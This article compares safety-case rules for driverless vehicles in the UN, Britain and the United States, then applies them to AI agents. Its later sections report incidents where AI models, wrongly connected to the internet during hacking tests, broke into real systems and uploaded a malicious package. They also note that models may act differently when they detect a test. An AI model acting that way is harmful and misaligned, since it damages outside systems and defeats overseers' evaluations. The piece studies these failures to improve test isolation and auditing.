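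*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new driving rules as consistent with Regulation 155 and with Regulation 156, which covers software updates. Even under consistent rules, the security and safety assessments can both miss the same problem. Suppose someone jams the radio link and the taxis stop wherever they are. A security assessor may be satisfied because no forged message reached the brakes, while a safety assessor may treat lost contact as a rare fault that affects one car at a time. Unless they compare their assumptions, neither may consider what happens if all 1,000 taxis stop at once. The taxi company can reduce this risk by writing one argument for both assessors, with the threat model as a premise of the safety case.

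### Britain: one case for the trial and another for the product

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. Meeting the second aim does not excuse failing the first, so a company can't offset a fleet's dangerous behaviour near school buses with fewer crashes elsewhere. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. Cruise's incomplete first reports on the San Francisco accident show why such a rule is useful.

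Most of this system is not yet in operation. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, July 2026) reported that type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring still needed secondary legislation, guidance and procedures. Gardner, a lawyer, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements and Britain to add its own authorisation and licensing.

A British safety case for approval may resemble one proposed by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) for low-speed automated vehicles. Under that proposal, the safety case report would define the vehicles and how they will operate, then present the safety analysis, the tests and the management system. It must also include an argument that this evidence is complete enough to support the claims. This requirement guards against the common weakness of presenting many test results without explaining why they are sufficient.

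Under the UK government's code of practice, a company can test an automated vehicle on public roads without a special permit if a driver or operator is ready to take control and the vehicle meets the ordinary legal requirements. The company should also have a safety case. PAS 1881, a specification from the British standards body BSI, sets out what that case should cover. Its 2020 edition covers trials and testing, and the 2022 edition covers operational safety more widely.

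A trial safety case supports the claim that a particular trial, on particular roads and with particular people supervising, is safe enough to run. It may rest almost entirely on an alert operator. A company could therefore have an excellent trial safety case for software that would crash every hour if left unsupervised. This is acceptable because the purpose of a trial is to find such faults. But when the company removes the operator, it loses its main evidence for safety and has to write a new argument.

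### The United States: the manufacturer certifies itself

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and nobody approves a vehicle before sale. There is no federal standard for automated driving yet. US representatives supported the UN rules, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations. NHTSA's consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027. In Congress, Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill proposes a safety case, would clarify and expand NHTSA's powers, and is intended to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. States already use their current powers. California, for example, barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

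Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The manufacturer alone would then decide whether its car was safe enough for public roads. Consumer Reports would accept either an evaluation directed by NHTSA or a check by independent experts.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that a review before launch amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff to do. It says that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN text calls for. The draft set no time limit for a decision and provided no way to appeal, so reviews might delay cars that would save lives. It is also unclear who would be responsible if a reviewer approved a case and the car then proved dangerous, whereas under self-certification the manufacturer is always responsible.

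The point about responsibility is a good one, because official approval can make a company less careful. But if no regulator yet has the capacity to judge these arguments, that is a reason to give regulators more experts, and to doubt that a company's managers can judge the arguments unaided.

Self-certification also works best when outsiders can repeat the test. If a manufacturer certifies that its car stops from 60 mph within a certain distance, anyone can buy the car and measure the distance. A driverless taxi company would be certifying its own reasoning, including the claim that its hazard list is complete. Outsiders can't test that claim by measuring the taxi, so they could find an error only by reading the argument or waiting for an accident.

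The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the carmakers would accept a rule under which NHTSA reviews documents and audits companies after launch. They mainly object to needing the regulator's approval before launch. For ordinary driving faults in a small fleet, a review in the first months might be enough, because crashes and near misses soon provide other evidence. A review at that stage is less suitable for security, because years can pass without incident before an attack that affects every car.

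The regimes also differ in what they take a trial to show.

| Regime | Who judges the safety argument before launch | What a road trial is for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | One of three kinds of test that support the safety case | Due in force around 30 January 2027 |
| Britain, trials | The company running the trial | Gathering evidence, once the trial itself is safe enough | Code of practice and PAS 1881 in use |
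| Britain, authorised vehicles | The government, under the 2024 Act | Supporting evidence | Detailed rules unfinished in July 2026 |
| United States, federal rules | The manufacturer | No trial required; companies report crashes afterwards | Voluntary guidance under consultation |

None of these regimes treats a trial without incidents as proof that a vehicle is safe. In the American system, though, the first years of commercial operation serve much of the purpose of the trial and review used elsewhere.

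### Safety cases for AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It can damage computer systems that people depend on. Developers and research institutes have begun to write safety cases for such models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted to behave well although it could do harm, and that other credible AI systems judge it to be safe.

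In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them from Britain's AI Safety Institute, worked out the first kind of argument for hacking. They begin with ways a model could help an attacker, derive test tasks that stand in for each, and define the conditions for running them. If the model fails the tasks, this supports the claim that it lacks the dangerous ability. They set out the argument in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, which engineers also use for vehicles and power stations.

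The argument that a model is safe because it can't do a dangerous task depends on how hard the testers tried, since a model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with better ones. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview are too good at hacking for this argument to apply there, so their developers have to argue from safeguards or from the models' behaviour.

Much of the method carries over from vehicles. The developer still has to state a claim, list the reasons to doubt it, record which version was tested and reopen the assurance case when something changes. The developer also needs to act quickly when the case fails, as in Barrett and colleagues' example of withdrawing an unsafe function within a week.

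The idea of an operating domain is harder to apply to an AI agent. The taxi company can restrict its cars to one city in ordinary weather, but an agent that can browse the web and run programs may receive almost any task. A developer can still narrow the domain by limiting the agent's tools, for example by letting it read a company's files but not change them. Each new tool then needs its own argument, much as a new city does for the taxis.

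Accident statistics are also harder to apply to AI agents than to self-driving cars. Waymo can divide injuries by miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on the same streets. An agent's tasks have no common unit, since a million requests to summarise an email are no evidence about a single request to reorganise a hospital's database. There is also no obvious human benchmark for an agent that may do thousands of jobs at once. A developer could compare failure rates within one narrow kind of task, but would have to avoid combining them into a general record.

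Testing a language model also differs from testing a car on a track because the model may detect that it is in a test, or mistake real use for one, and change its behaviour. Test results therefore support a claim about real use only if the developer can show that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

### When the test is connected to the real world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September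 2026).

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models did not act as their developer intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate incident reported by British government testers. A careful human tester who saw signs that the targets were real would stop and ask, which weakens the defence that a human told the targets were fictional would also have attacked them.

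A developer might have counted on two barriers here, the closed network and the model's own caution. If each failed once in 100 tests, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000. An assessor who relied on that figure would have been far too confident, because the barriers in these incidents were not independent. The configuration mistake removed the first, and the statement that everything was simulated weakened the second by giving the models a reason to ignore what they saw.

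A claim that a test is isolated needs its own evidence. Suppose a laboratory sets up 2,000 test environments a year, and one in 500 has an unintended internet connection. Four tests a year would then run on the open internet. Unlike a car on a private track, the agents in those tests would be searching for gaps that let them into other computers.

In a short isolation case, a laboratory might claim that nothing the agent does in the test can reach a system outside it. Reading the configuration file is weak evidence for this, because the file itself may contain the mistake. The laboratory gets better evidence by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run and after any change to the setup. It should also check that the environment contains no working passwords for real services, and have a separate system watch outgoing traffic and cut the connection. As with the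 attack tests on the taxi, a failed attempt to get out does not prove that the agent is contained, especially when the agent is a better hacker than the tester. For the most dangerous tests, a machine with no physical connection to any outside network gives stronger grounds for the claim.

Some abilities, such as finding information on the live web, are hard to test in isolation. Testing them is like trialling a vehicle on a public road, and needs the equivalent of a PAS 1881 safety case, with limits on what the agent may do and somebody ready to stop it. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further unintended actions on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes the tests safer but leaves the company with less evidence about how its models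 behave online, where customers will use them.

### Outside audits under the White House accord

Anthropic assessed its own models in September, so Consumer Reports' objection to self-certified safety cases applies to that assessment too. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

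The auditors may therefore be in place a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The companies will also choose and pay them, whereas under Regulation 185 a public authority decides whether to approve the vehicle. Carmakers asked about the UN audits what qualifications the auditors need, how often they should come, and who is responsible if they miss something. The same questions apply to these audits.

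An audit of internal controls, like the UN audit of a safety management system, can show that a company has procedures and follows them, but not that a particular model is safe to release. Test isolation would be a good subject for a first audit, because checking it doesn't require agreement on how to measure a model's intentions. An auditor could pick 20 recent test environments at random, have them rebuilt exactly as they were, and try to reach the internet from each.
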